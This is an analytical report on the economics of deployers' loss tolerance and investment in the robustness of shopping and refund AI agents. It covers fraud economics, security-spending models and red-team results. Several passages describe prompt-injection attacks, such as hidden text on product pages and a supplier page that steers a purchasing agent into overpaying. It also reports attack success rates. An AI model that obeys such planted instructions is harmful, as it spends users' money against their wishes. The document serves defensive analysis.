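# How deployers' tolerance of losses shapes investment in the robustness of AI agents

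## What does it mean for a firm to tolerate losses from an AI agent?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. A chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, while an agent can also look up the order, determine that the customer is owed a refund, and send it. Firms now let agents buy goods, issue refunds and transfer funds, so agents can also lose money. The deployer is the firm that uses an agent in its own business or offers it to customers. It has to decide how much to spend on making the agent hard to fool and how much loss to tolerate.

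Loss tolerance is a firm's willingness to keep operating with a known level of losses from fraud and error. Shops routinely write off stolen stock and banks budget for card fraud, because past a certain point preventing theft costs more than the theft itself. The worry is that firms with a high loss tolerance will leave their AI agents easy to manipulate. Whether that worry is justified depends largely on who pays for the losses, which the term "loss tolerance" does not specify.

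### A refund agent and a shopping agent

Two agents serve as examples. The refund agent, used by an online shop, reads customers' chat messages and the order record, and can return money up to some limit without asking the staff. The shopping agent works for consumers. If someone asks for a television under $600 that suits a games console, it searches, compares products, fills a basket and pays. The firm offering it is an agent platform, a deployer whose agent buys or pays on behalf of consumers.

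Someone can manipulate either agent into losing money. A customer may falsely tell the refund agent that a parcel never came, a lie that might also work on a clerk. Or the customer may paste in a fake notice that a manager has already approved the refund, a trick aimed at the software. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that fraudsters can use their own agents to repeat the cycle of purchase, complaint and refund. A dishonest seller can write a listing that steers the shopping agent towards a look-alike product, a larger quantity or a higher price.

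Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, which is called agent error. The card network Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. Roberts (2026) explained in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the shopper was another AI agent that volunteered only some of its requirements, so the model had to ask good questions. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision to buy or not to buy. Models passed 57.2% of runs overall, with the best model passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. A model passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

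The failed runs that matter for losses are the 54% that still ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the shopper by luck, since a model could also fail for asking the shopper too little. Visa tested how models choose a product but has not yet tested payment. The five most expensive models to run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest, so deployers may already be choosing between lower costs and fewer mistakes when they pick a model.

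Some agent errors look like successes to everyone except the customer. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

Finally, an agent can act correctly and still cost somebody money. Suppose the shopping agent buys the shoes its user asked for, and the user then tells her bank that she never wanted them. Payment providers generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, and Hogan Lovells's lawyers expect some customers to exploit the ambiguity by blaming the agent. Similarly, when the refund agent correctly rejects a claim, the customer can go to the bank and dispute the original card payment. If the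 bank sides with the customer, the result is a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's side. Making the agent harder to manipulate does not prevent false disputes of this kind, but good records of what the user asked for and approved might.

### Robustness and prompt injection

Adversarial robustness is how well an agent keeps doing what it should when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. An agent can have a low error rate without being robust. Suppose the refund agent mishandles one ordinary conversation in 10,000, a rate the shop would be very happy with. An attacker who finds the wording that makes it fail can still use that wording repeatedly and share it with others. Similarly, a model that did well in Visa's test might be easy to cheat, since nobody in the test was trying to cheat it.

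The most relevant attack for agents that read web pages is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it serve the attacker. Suppose a web page about a steel kettle includes a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to describe the kettle as purple. Human visitors can't see the line, but an agent comparing kettles reads it with the rest of the page and may tell its user that the kettle is purple. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of words, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

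If the instruction were "order four" instead of "describe the kettle as purple", it would cause a loss. Hogan Lovells says such instructions can appear in product listings, advertisements and reviews. The resulting purchase uses the right account and credentials and may be within the limit the user set, so fraud checks that look for stolen cards are unlikely to catch it.

A deployer can spend on robustness by paying for a better model, screening what the agent reads, capping the amounts the agent may move, or having a person approve each payment. Some of these measures also cost the deployer sales, because a check that stops a fraudster also delays honest customers, some of whom will give up and shop elsewhere.

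### Who controls what in an agent's purchase

The refund agent's case is fairly simple. The shop deploys the agent, sets its limits and pays the refunds from its own account. Only one other firm, the model provider, has much influence over the agent's behaviour. It trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. A purchase by a shopping agent involves more people.

| Party | What it controls |
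|---|---|
| Consumer | The instruction, the spending limit and, where the platform asks for it, approval of the purchase |
| Agent platform | The choice of model, the sites and tools the agent can reach, and the checks before it pays |
| Model provider | The training of the model, including how well it resists hidden instructions |
| Merchant | The product page, price, delivery and returns, and whether agents may use the site |
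| Acquirer (the bank that handles card payments for the merchant) | The merchant's access to card payments |
| Card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) | The rules that issuers and acquirers follow, including those for disputes, and the messages between them |
| Issuer (the bank that gave the consumer the card) | Approval or refusal of each payment, and the cardholder's account |

One firm can play several of these roles. American Express runs a card network and issues most of its own cards. OpenAI trains models and offers shopping agents that run on them, so it is both a model provider and an agent platform.

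Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how purchases work in ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which leaves a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token that stands in for the card, with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. The merchant still controls pricing, delivery and returns, and the cardholder keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes.

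The token limits what a thief can steal. It does not help when a listing misleads the agent into buying the wrong television, because the purchase itself is genuine. Wallet relies on the user to notice that mistake on the approval screen. This leaves some of the protection to consumers, who may be tired, in a hurry, or unable to tell one television from another. People often ask an agent because they cannot tell the products apart.

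The party that bears a loss from an AI agent may not be the one that could have prevented it. Only the model provider can retrain the model, and only the merchant can remove a poisoned review from its own site, but the consumer may be left with the wrong goods. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the payments lawyer David Tilbury observes that liability used to be divided among consumers, payment providers and merchants, and that agents add the model developer and the deploying business. Tilbury knew of no guidance on which of them is responsible when an agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant.

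### Agents that pay, as of late 2026

Few people let an agent pay for them yet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but the company opened Wallet only to Pro subscribers in the United States, through its "dots" agents. Wagman recounts that this was OpenAI's second try, after it shelved a checkout inside ChatGPT's conversations earlier in 2026. Amazon stops OpenAI's agents from buying on its platform, Constantin reported, and United Airlines said in the week of Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets.

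In an early measure of demand, agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants of every kind accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Lack of trust is part of the explanation. In a survey that Visa published in September, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

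At this volume the losses must be small too, and nobody has years of claims to calculate a normal loss rate from. The approval step also limits losses for now. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents buy things without approval, within limits on spending, category or period. Wagman thinks this is bound to happen because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout. If so, much of the protection will disappear just as volumes grow, and platforms will have to decide how to replace it.

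### Chosen, survivable and passed-on losses

When a firm knows that its agent loses money and does nothing about it, there are at least three possible explanations, which can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

A firm may choose to accept a loss because preventing it would cost more. Suppose a shop's AI agent wrongly pays out $40,000 a year in refunds (the figures here are invented). Having staff review doubtful cases would prevent $30,000 of that loss but cost $60,000, including the business lost from honest customers it drives away, so the shop is better off without the review. If the shop bears the whole loss itself, it is hard to say that it spends too little on prevention.

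A firm may also tolerate a loss because it is rich enough to survive it. A retailer with $10 billion in sales will hardly notice losing $40,000, while a shop with $200,000 in sales might close. Yet if a cheaper check costs $10,000 and prevents the same $30,000 in losses, both firms gain $20,000 by buying it. Wealth alone does not change that gain, although it may well affect how soon a senior manager calculates it.

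The remaining possibility is that other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a platform's shopping agents make $1 million of bad purchases a year, of which consumers, merchants and banks absorb $900,000. The platform's loss share, the fraction of the expected loss that it pays itself, is 10%. A protection that costs $300,000 and halves the losses would leave everyone together $200,000 better off. But the platform would spend $300,000 to save itself $50,000, so it declines. Economists call the part it ignores an externality, a cost of a firm's choice that people outside the firm bear without compensation. Losing angry users would push the platform's true share above 10%, but many would have to leave to make the protection worth buying.

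Whether loss-tolerant firms underinvest in robustness depends on which of the three cases applies. A firm that has weighed a loss it bears in full generally does not underinvest. If a firm tolerates losses merely because it is rich, the answer depends on whether comfort has made it inattentive. When others bear the losses, we should expect underinvestment unless a contract, a regulator, the fear of losing customers or some other pressure gives the firm a reason to invest.

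Real arrangements mix these. In April 2026 American Express promised to protect its cardholders from erroneous purchases by AI agents registered with it. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, when asked about the cost, said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more spending to the network. American Express is thus choosing to accept losses in return for volume. It limits them by giving payment credentials only to agents it has verified, though verification establishes whose agent is buying, not whether a listing has fooled the agent. Unless American Express recovers the money from the platform that built the agent, the same promise could spare that platform both the bill and the angry customer that an error would otherwise have brought.

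## How much loss does a firm accept when the loss is its own?

A shop that pays for every bad refund itself should prevent them only up to the point where further prevention would cost more than it saves. That point depends on the shop's margins, the effect on honest customers, and how quickly the returns on prevention diminish.

### Why a seller puts up with some fraud

McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, a widely quoted essay from September 2022, considers a thief who uses a stolen card number to buy goods. Fraud of this kind costs the world something like $10 billion to $20 billion a year, and the seller usually ends up paying. The cardholder passes the loss to the issuer, less at most $50, which American issuers nearly always waive. The issuer recovers the money from the seller's payment processor, and the processor recovers it from the seller. (McKenzie credits the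 $50 cap to Regulation E, a US rule that covers debit cards and electronic transfers. For credit cards the cap comes from Regulation Z.)

McKenzie thinks it would be silly for a new director of fraud to propose a target of zero fraud to the chief executive, just as it would be silly for a marketing director to aim to spend nothing on marketing. Firms that check for fraud also lose some honest sales. Asking for a billing address helps to verify the card, but each extra field on a checkout form loses some sales. Letting people buy without an account brings in more orders and more fraud. If a shop vetted its customers as carefully as firms vet their accountants, it would sell very few sneakers, though it would lose almost none to thieves.

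McKenzie's *Fraud levels are a policy choice* traces the idea to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*, which calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity". Checking costs money and trust is productive, so choosing how much checking an economy does also means choosing roughly how much fraud it has.

People who run payments for large companies say much the same. In *The payments balancing act*, a panel discussion hosted by the payments company Stripe, Ana Leite of Microsoft joked that a firm that wants no fraud should close its business. Stripe's Raymond Lee advised sellers to set their fraud tolerance by their margin, and to raise it in periods such as Black Friday when they want new customers. Tolerance can go too far, though. His colleague Corinne Holland described a hypothetical firm that raised the share of payments approved from 87% to 91% and lost money. Its fees and disputes rose, and card issuers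 responded to the disputes by refusing more of its payments.

This reasoning works because the seller who sets the fraud checks also pays for the fraud. McKenzie makes an exception for cases like identity theft, where a firm can take risks at other people's expense, and he sees a good deal of room for regulation there.

### How the margin sets the cut-off

Suppose a seller has a doubtful order in front of it, with a probability q that the buyer is a thief. If the buyer is honest, the seller earns its margin. If the buyer is a thief, the seller has to return the payment and has lost what the goods cost it. Accepting the order pays as long as

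(1 − q) × margin > q × cost.

A firm breaks even on a $100 sale when q equals its margin as a percentage of the price. A dispute usually also brings a fee, and a $25 fee lowers this break-even value of q.

| | Software seller, 90% margin | Electronics seller, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the buyer is honest | $90 | $10 |
| Cost of the goods if the buyer is a thief | $10 | $90 |
| Highest acceptable chance of fraud | 90% | 10% |
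| The same, with a $25 dispute fee | 72% | 8% |

So the software seller should accept an order that is more likely than not to be fraudulent. Few sellers would accept a 72% chance of fraud, partly because card networks penalise those with too many disputes. But these cut-offs are the highest risk a seller would accept on any order, and most orders are far less risky. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one in 1,000 online payments, and reports that Radar, its screening tool, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones.

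At those two rates, the same filter can help one seller and hurt another. Of a million $100 orders, about 1,000 come from thieves, and a filter with Radar's error rate turns away about 1,000 honest buyers. Suppose, generously, that it also catches every thief. The electronics seller saves $90,000 in goods and gives up $10,000 in profit, while the software seller saves $10,000 and gives up $90,000. Even with another $25,000 saved in dispute fees, the software seller would do better with no filter or a much more lenient one.

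The refund agent faces a similar choice. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund, saying a parcel never came. Paying costs the shop $40 whether or not the claim is true. Refusing a liar costs nothing if the liar gives up. But an honest customer who is refused may dispute the card payment and win, which costs the shop $40 plus the $25 fee, and the shop may also lose $35 of future profit, for a total of $100. If q is the chance that the claim is false, paying costs less when (1 − q) × $100 is more than $40, which is true when q is below 60%. An agent that pays some claims that are probably false may therefore be doing what its owner wants.

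The weak point in all of these calculations is that q changes. Thieves return to sellers that let them through, and they tell others. Wayfair's Curtis Crawford said on the same panel that when an attack comes, the seller has to tighten its controls for a while and accept worse figures elsewhere. Estimating q is also harder when the thief looks like a good customer. McKenzie points out that stolen accounts with a long, clean history do more damage than new ones, because sellers have learned to trust them. A hijacked shopping agent would also look like a good customer to a merchant, since it comes with a real customer's account.

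### The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

The margin rule applies to one order at a time. A deployer also has to decide how much to spend on protection that covers every order, such as a better AI model or a team of reviewers. Gordon and Loeb presented the standard economic model for this decision in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They wrote about protecting information, but remarked that the model could cover other assets too.

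A firm faces some probability of attack, some probability that an attack succeeds (the vulnerability), and a loss if it does. The expected loss is the product of the three. Spending on security lowers the vulnerability, with diminishing returns, but no finite budget brings it to zero. To maximise the expected loss prevented minus the money spent, the firm spends until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

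Suppose a firm expects to lose $16 million a year if it does nothing, and that spending z million dollars leaves a residual loss of $16/(1 + z) million a year.

| Spending ($m) | Residual loss ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

The firm's total cost, in millions of dollars, is its spending z plus its remaining losses 16/(1 + z). The slope of this total, 1 − 16/(1 + z)², is zero at z = 3, so the firm spends $3 million, accepts $4 million of losses and pays $7 million in all. A fourth million would prevent only $0.8 million of losses. Spending $15 million would eliminate 94% of the losses, but the total would be $16 million, the same as if the firm had spent nothing.

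This firm loses more to fraud than it spends on preventing it, but no other level of spending would lower its total cost, so a large remaining loss is not, on its own, evidence of underinvestment.

The $3 million is about 19% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of loss curve, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The curve in the example belongs to a subgroup of the first family, and the ceiling for that subgroup is 25%. A firm on that curve reaches the ceiling when its expected loss is $4 million and the best amount to spend is $1 million.

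The origin of 1/e is easier to see in the second family, where each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. Spending z shrinks an expected loss E to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how productive the spending is. The last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss when z = ln(kE)/k, which is ln(kE)/(kE) as a share of the expected loss. Here kE is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If the first dollar prevents $10 of loss, the firm should spend 23% of its expected loss. If it prevents $2.72, the share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 37%. If it prevents a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing.

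In the second family, very vulnerable things are so expensive to protect that the firm may do best to spend nothing on protecting them. With one set of values, Gordon and Loeb found that spending was worthwhile only when the vulnerability was between about 10% and 70%. If nearly any attacker can fool an agent, its deployer may gain little from a modest security budget and do better to keep the agent away from money.

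### How far the 37% figure can be trusted

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn the result into a budget rule for AI agents. They advise spending no more than a third of the expected harm on human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping, and regard anything more as over-insurance.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether this ceiling held for every curve that met their assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that it does not. On some curves that meet the original assumptions, the best spend comes close to 50% of the expected loss. Without a technical requirement about smoothness, it can come close to 100%. If spending $z million cuts the same $16 million exposure to 16 × (1 − z/16)² million, a limiting case of Willemson's curves, the best spend is $8 million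 and the residual loss is again $4 million. Two firms with the same exposure and the same residual loss can therefore have very different security budgets, each the best choice for that firm.

Later work restored the rule under other conditions. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a general proof in 2012, which must exclude curves like Willemson's. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that, in practice, the 37% rule requires a firm to find the best set of measures it can buy with any given budget. That is difficult for a firm protecting a shopping agent in 2026, because it has few past losses to learn from. Even where the rule fails, a firm comparing expected costs should not spend more on protection than the loss it expects.

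Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, whereas real attackers look for weak targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards. In that model, the Gordon-Loeb level of investment is too low over wide ranges of vulnerability, and the defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender moves first and the attacker responds. If finding or repairing weaknesses is cheap enough, the defender does best to invest until attacking is unprofitable. At moderate costs, the defender invests in both finding and repairing weaknesses, but attacks continue, and in one such case a third of them succeed.

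Attacks on agents may also arrive in bursts, as people share a wording that works. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original static model to cover such bursts. All of these refinements change how much the firm should spend, but a firm that pays the whole loss still has an incentive to work out the right amount.

### What a robust model may cost in accuracy

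Protection costs firms money and sales. A more robust model may also be slightly worse at its ordinary work, since training it to ignore suspicious signals can make it ignore useful ones. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked how much accuracy a firm should be willing to give up. They focused mainly on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as honest and fraudulent payments.

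Suppose that a standard model gets a share A of normal inputs right, that a share p of all inputs is hostile, and that every hostile input fools it. A robust model gives up an amount d of accuracy, but it fails on hostile inputs no more often than on normal ones. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a hostile one costs cₐ. The expected cost per input is then

- standard model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + d) + cₐp(1 − A + d)

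Switching to the robust model adds cₙ(1 − p)d in ordinary errors and saves cₐp(A − d) in hostile ones. These balance when

d = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

(The simplified equation in the paper drops a factor, so this one follows directly from the two costs above.)

If the standard model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are hostile and all errors cost the same, the most accuracy a firm can give up for robustness, d, is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model that is less than 94.05% accurate is then not worth using, even if it costs nothing to train. If an error on a hostile input costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the firm can give up about 8.7 points. If it costs a hundred times as much, the firm can give up nearly 48 points, and almost any robust model is worth using.

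Raff and colleagues concluded that most companies should not build robust models. Their reasons included the rarity of real attacks and the computing needed for training, which they estimated at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. They acknowledged that an error caused by an attacker can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one, and the formula's result depends heavily on this difference. An ordinary mistake by the refund agent might cost $20, but an attacker will ask for the largest refund the agent can give.

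### Caps, delays and approval instead of a better model

In the 2025 version of their argument, Raff and colleagues say that a firm can often protect the system around a model more cheaply than the model itself. The measures they list include barriers to entry such as registering a credit card, hand-written rules, regular retraining so that old attacks stop working, audits of random samples, customer identity checks, and human approval. In one of their cases, a Chinese tax office relied on face recognition to validate invoices, and fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to obtain $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, rather than a more robust face recogniser.

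They do not discuss spending caps or delays, but both fit the argument. Suppose an ordinary error by a shopping agent costs $50 and a hijacked purchase costs $500. At the attack rate and accuracy used above, the platform could give up 8.7 points of accuracy for a robust model. If it caps each purchase at $50, both errors cost the same, and it could give up only 0.95 points. The platform also has to cap total spending, or the attacker will make 40 purchases of $50.

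Darapaneni and colleagues emphasise the danger of repetition. They imagine a manufacturer's purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent orders at 20% above the market price, and does so 40 times before the monthly review. If each order is worth $1,000 at market prices, the loss is $8,000. Weekly reviews would have caught the problem after about ten orders, for a loss of $2,000. Holding orders for a day before they become final would also let a reviewer cancel some of them, but it would slow deliveries.

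How many actions a person should approve depends on what a review costs. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of one review, h is the harm expected from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far unreviewed mistakes feed further mistakes. When h is greater than c, the firm should review everything. When it is lower, the best unreviewed share is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 100%. With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should handle 78% of actions alone. If harm rises to 80% of the review cost, that falls to about 8%. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, so the formula is better at showing what to measure than at giving an answer.

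A deployer can also use the agent less, or give it less authority. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon-Loeb approach to a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and more power to act, so a breach does more damage. Once the firm has chosen its best security spending, the best level of deployment works out as

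θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

where θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ is how severe a breach would be. (This holds when λθ is at least 1.) If μ and λ are both 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 cuts the best deployment from 2 to 1, and deployment returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. A firm that pays for its own breaches may therefore respond to a better model by using it less. The effect disappears if the firm can give the better model no more access than the old one had, which is another argument for caps.

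### Does the argument carry over to agents?

The case against robust models is in one respect stronger for agents than for classifiers. An agent can lose money only through a few actions, such as paying or refunding, and a cap on those actions limits the loss no matter how the attacker fooled the model. Robustness training gives no such assurance. According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), training against known attacks may give some protection against unknown ones, but nobody can say how much. The break-even formula favors robust models because it assumes they resist nearly every attack. If training stops only half of them, the acceptable accuracy loss in the ten-times case falls from 8.7 points to about 5.

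Other parts of the argument don't apply well to agents. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for financial institutions, targets that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models other firms build on. An agent with access to a payment card is a high-reward target, and its model often comes from a company that supplies many other firms. Their argument also relies on attacks being rare. Attacks on an agent may be rare today but become common within a week of somebody publishing wording that works.

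The substitutes also make an agent less useful. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever invoice has arrived, the agent has to take the amount and the payee from a document that somebody else wrote. A rule that it must obey only the user's own words would stop it from doing the job. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that 34 could not handle tasks of this kind. Human approval can handle them, but then the agent no longer works on its own. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen has this drawback, although the user does the reviewing, so the platform does not pay for it.

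Making agents robust now reduces their accuracy less than it used to, at least in some tests. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a trained defence lowered one model's success on ordinary agent tasks from 93.81% to 92.78%, while a competing trained defence lowered it to 84.54%. If task success stands in for accuracy and 1% of tasks are hostile, the first defence breaks even when the loss from a hostile error is about 1.1 times the loss from an ordinary one, and the second when it is about 11 times. The benchmark, AgentDojo, has only 97 ordinary tasks, so the drop under the first defence amounts to a single task and could easily be chance. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that a small model became more resistant to prompt injection without a broad loss of general ability.

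The 2023 advice is therefore only partly right. A deployer that pays its own losses should probably set caps first, since they also limit the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it makes sense to add a more robust model when that model is only about a point less accurate and a hijacked payment costs several times as much as an ordinary mistake.

### Why wealth drops out

None of these calculations includes the firm's wealth. In the $16 million example, a firm with assets of $W million ends the year with W − z − 16/(1 + z) million dollars. Whatever W is, this is highest when z is 3. A company with $100 billion and a company with $100 million should both spend $3 million and accept $4 million of losses, as long as they face the same exposure and can buy the same protection.

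The amount is also efficient for everyone together, because the firm pays for both the protection and all of the remaining loss. This changes once it pays only part of the loss. The firm does not fully count one cost. When a shop turns away an honest customer, it considers its own lost profit but not the customer's loss. That would lead the shop to check too much rather than too little.

The result depends on the firm being risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, not about how widely outcomes vary. Gordon and Loeb considered this assumption reasonable for most security decisions. They noted that a risk-averse firm would spend more, and excluded catastrophic losses from the model.

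If a firm is risk-averse, its wealth affects how much it will pay to avoid a loss. A 1% chance of losing $1 million to a hijacked agent is an expected loss of $10,000. A retailer with $1 billion would pay about $10,000 to remove that risk. A shop with $1.2 million would be nearly ruined by the loss. If it is equally averse to every halving of its wealth, a common way of modelling caution, it would pay up to about $21,000. Both payments prevent the same expected loss, so the extra $11,000 buys the shop's owner only peace of mind. A rich firm that spends less than a small one on the same exposure may therefore do so because the loss would hurt it less.

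## How exposed are agents that handle money, and what does protection cost?

To work out how much protection to buy, a deployer needs to know roughly how often attacks succeed and what each defence costs. Model providers and outside testers now measure attack success in some detail, but evidence on the cost of defences is patchier. Real losses are even harder to count, because a hijacked agent's purchase looks much like any other.

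### Attack success rates in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. It worked with several model developers and the British and American government bodies that test AI to turn the results into a benchmark. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the submitted attacks that worked on many models and set them in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user did not intend.

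Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | – | – | 9.2% |
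| Most other frontier models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

A deployer's choice of model therefore matters a lot, at least against attacks of this kind. But people wrote all of these attacks to beat other models, and Anthropic left out any model that the competitors had targeted directly. Someone who set out to fool Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more than 1% of the time. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the figures are one version old.

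OpenAI uses its own tests, so its numbers are not comparable with Gray Swan's. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections, which come from the person talking to the model, and 97.13% against indirect ones, which sit in something the model reads. The model therefore failed to stop about one in 10,000 direct injections and one in 35 indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The refund agent faces mostly direct injections, since its customers type into the chat. The shopping agent reads pages that strangers wrote, so it faces indirect injections, which models handle worse.

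### Attackers who adapt

Gray Swan also built Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attempts against particular scenarios, because replaying old attacks is a poor test of resistance to an attacker who learns from failure. Anthropic used Shade to test Fable 5.1 on coding tasks and on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had first developed against an older Claude model.

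| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
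| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The browsing test is the closest to what a shopping agent does. No attack got past the full set of safeguards in 1,100 attempts, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 4% chance of blocking every attempt.

The coding results come from tests with an unusually strong attacker. Shade trained on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test, and it had 200 tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

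The high coding rates are also due to Anthropic's filters, which send requests about cyberattacks or biology to an older model. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, since the attacks that set off the filter could also have been the most dangerous ones. Either way, a deployer that pays for a robust model may get a weaker one for part of the work, because of a safeguard against a different danger.

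Models have improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based test succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the same number of attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Mythos Preview model, reports that single attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against that model and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6.

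Attackers improve as well. Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9% to 57% when Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks. Next year's rate could be higher or lower than this year's, so a deployer has reason to favour protections that it can adjust quickly.

### Why a low rate can still mean frequent losses

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

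1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, reaching the same 63% takes 1,000 attempts, which is not many when attempts cost almost nothing. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes and so attacks every agent that summarises them. A one-line instruction hidden in a popular product listing works the same way. If 100,000 shopping agents read it and 0.1% follow it, the seller gets 100 bad orders.

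Real attempts are not independent. In the earlier coding test with safeguards, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. With 200 independent attempts per scenario at that rate, we would expect Shade to break about 98% of the scenarios, but it broke 45%. Every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attempts in others succeeded repeatedly.

When attempts are related, the pattern of losses changes more than the total. The average number of successes is still the number of attempts times p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. But a deployer whose agent has one bad weakness will see no losses for months and then many in a few days, so a monthly review is too slow.

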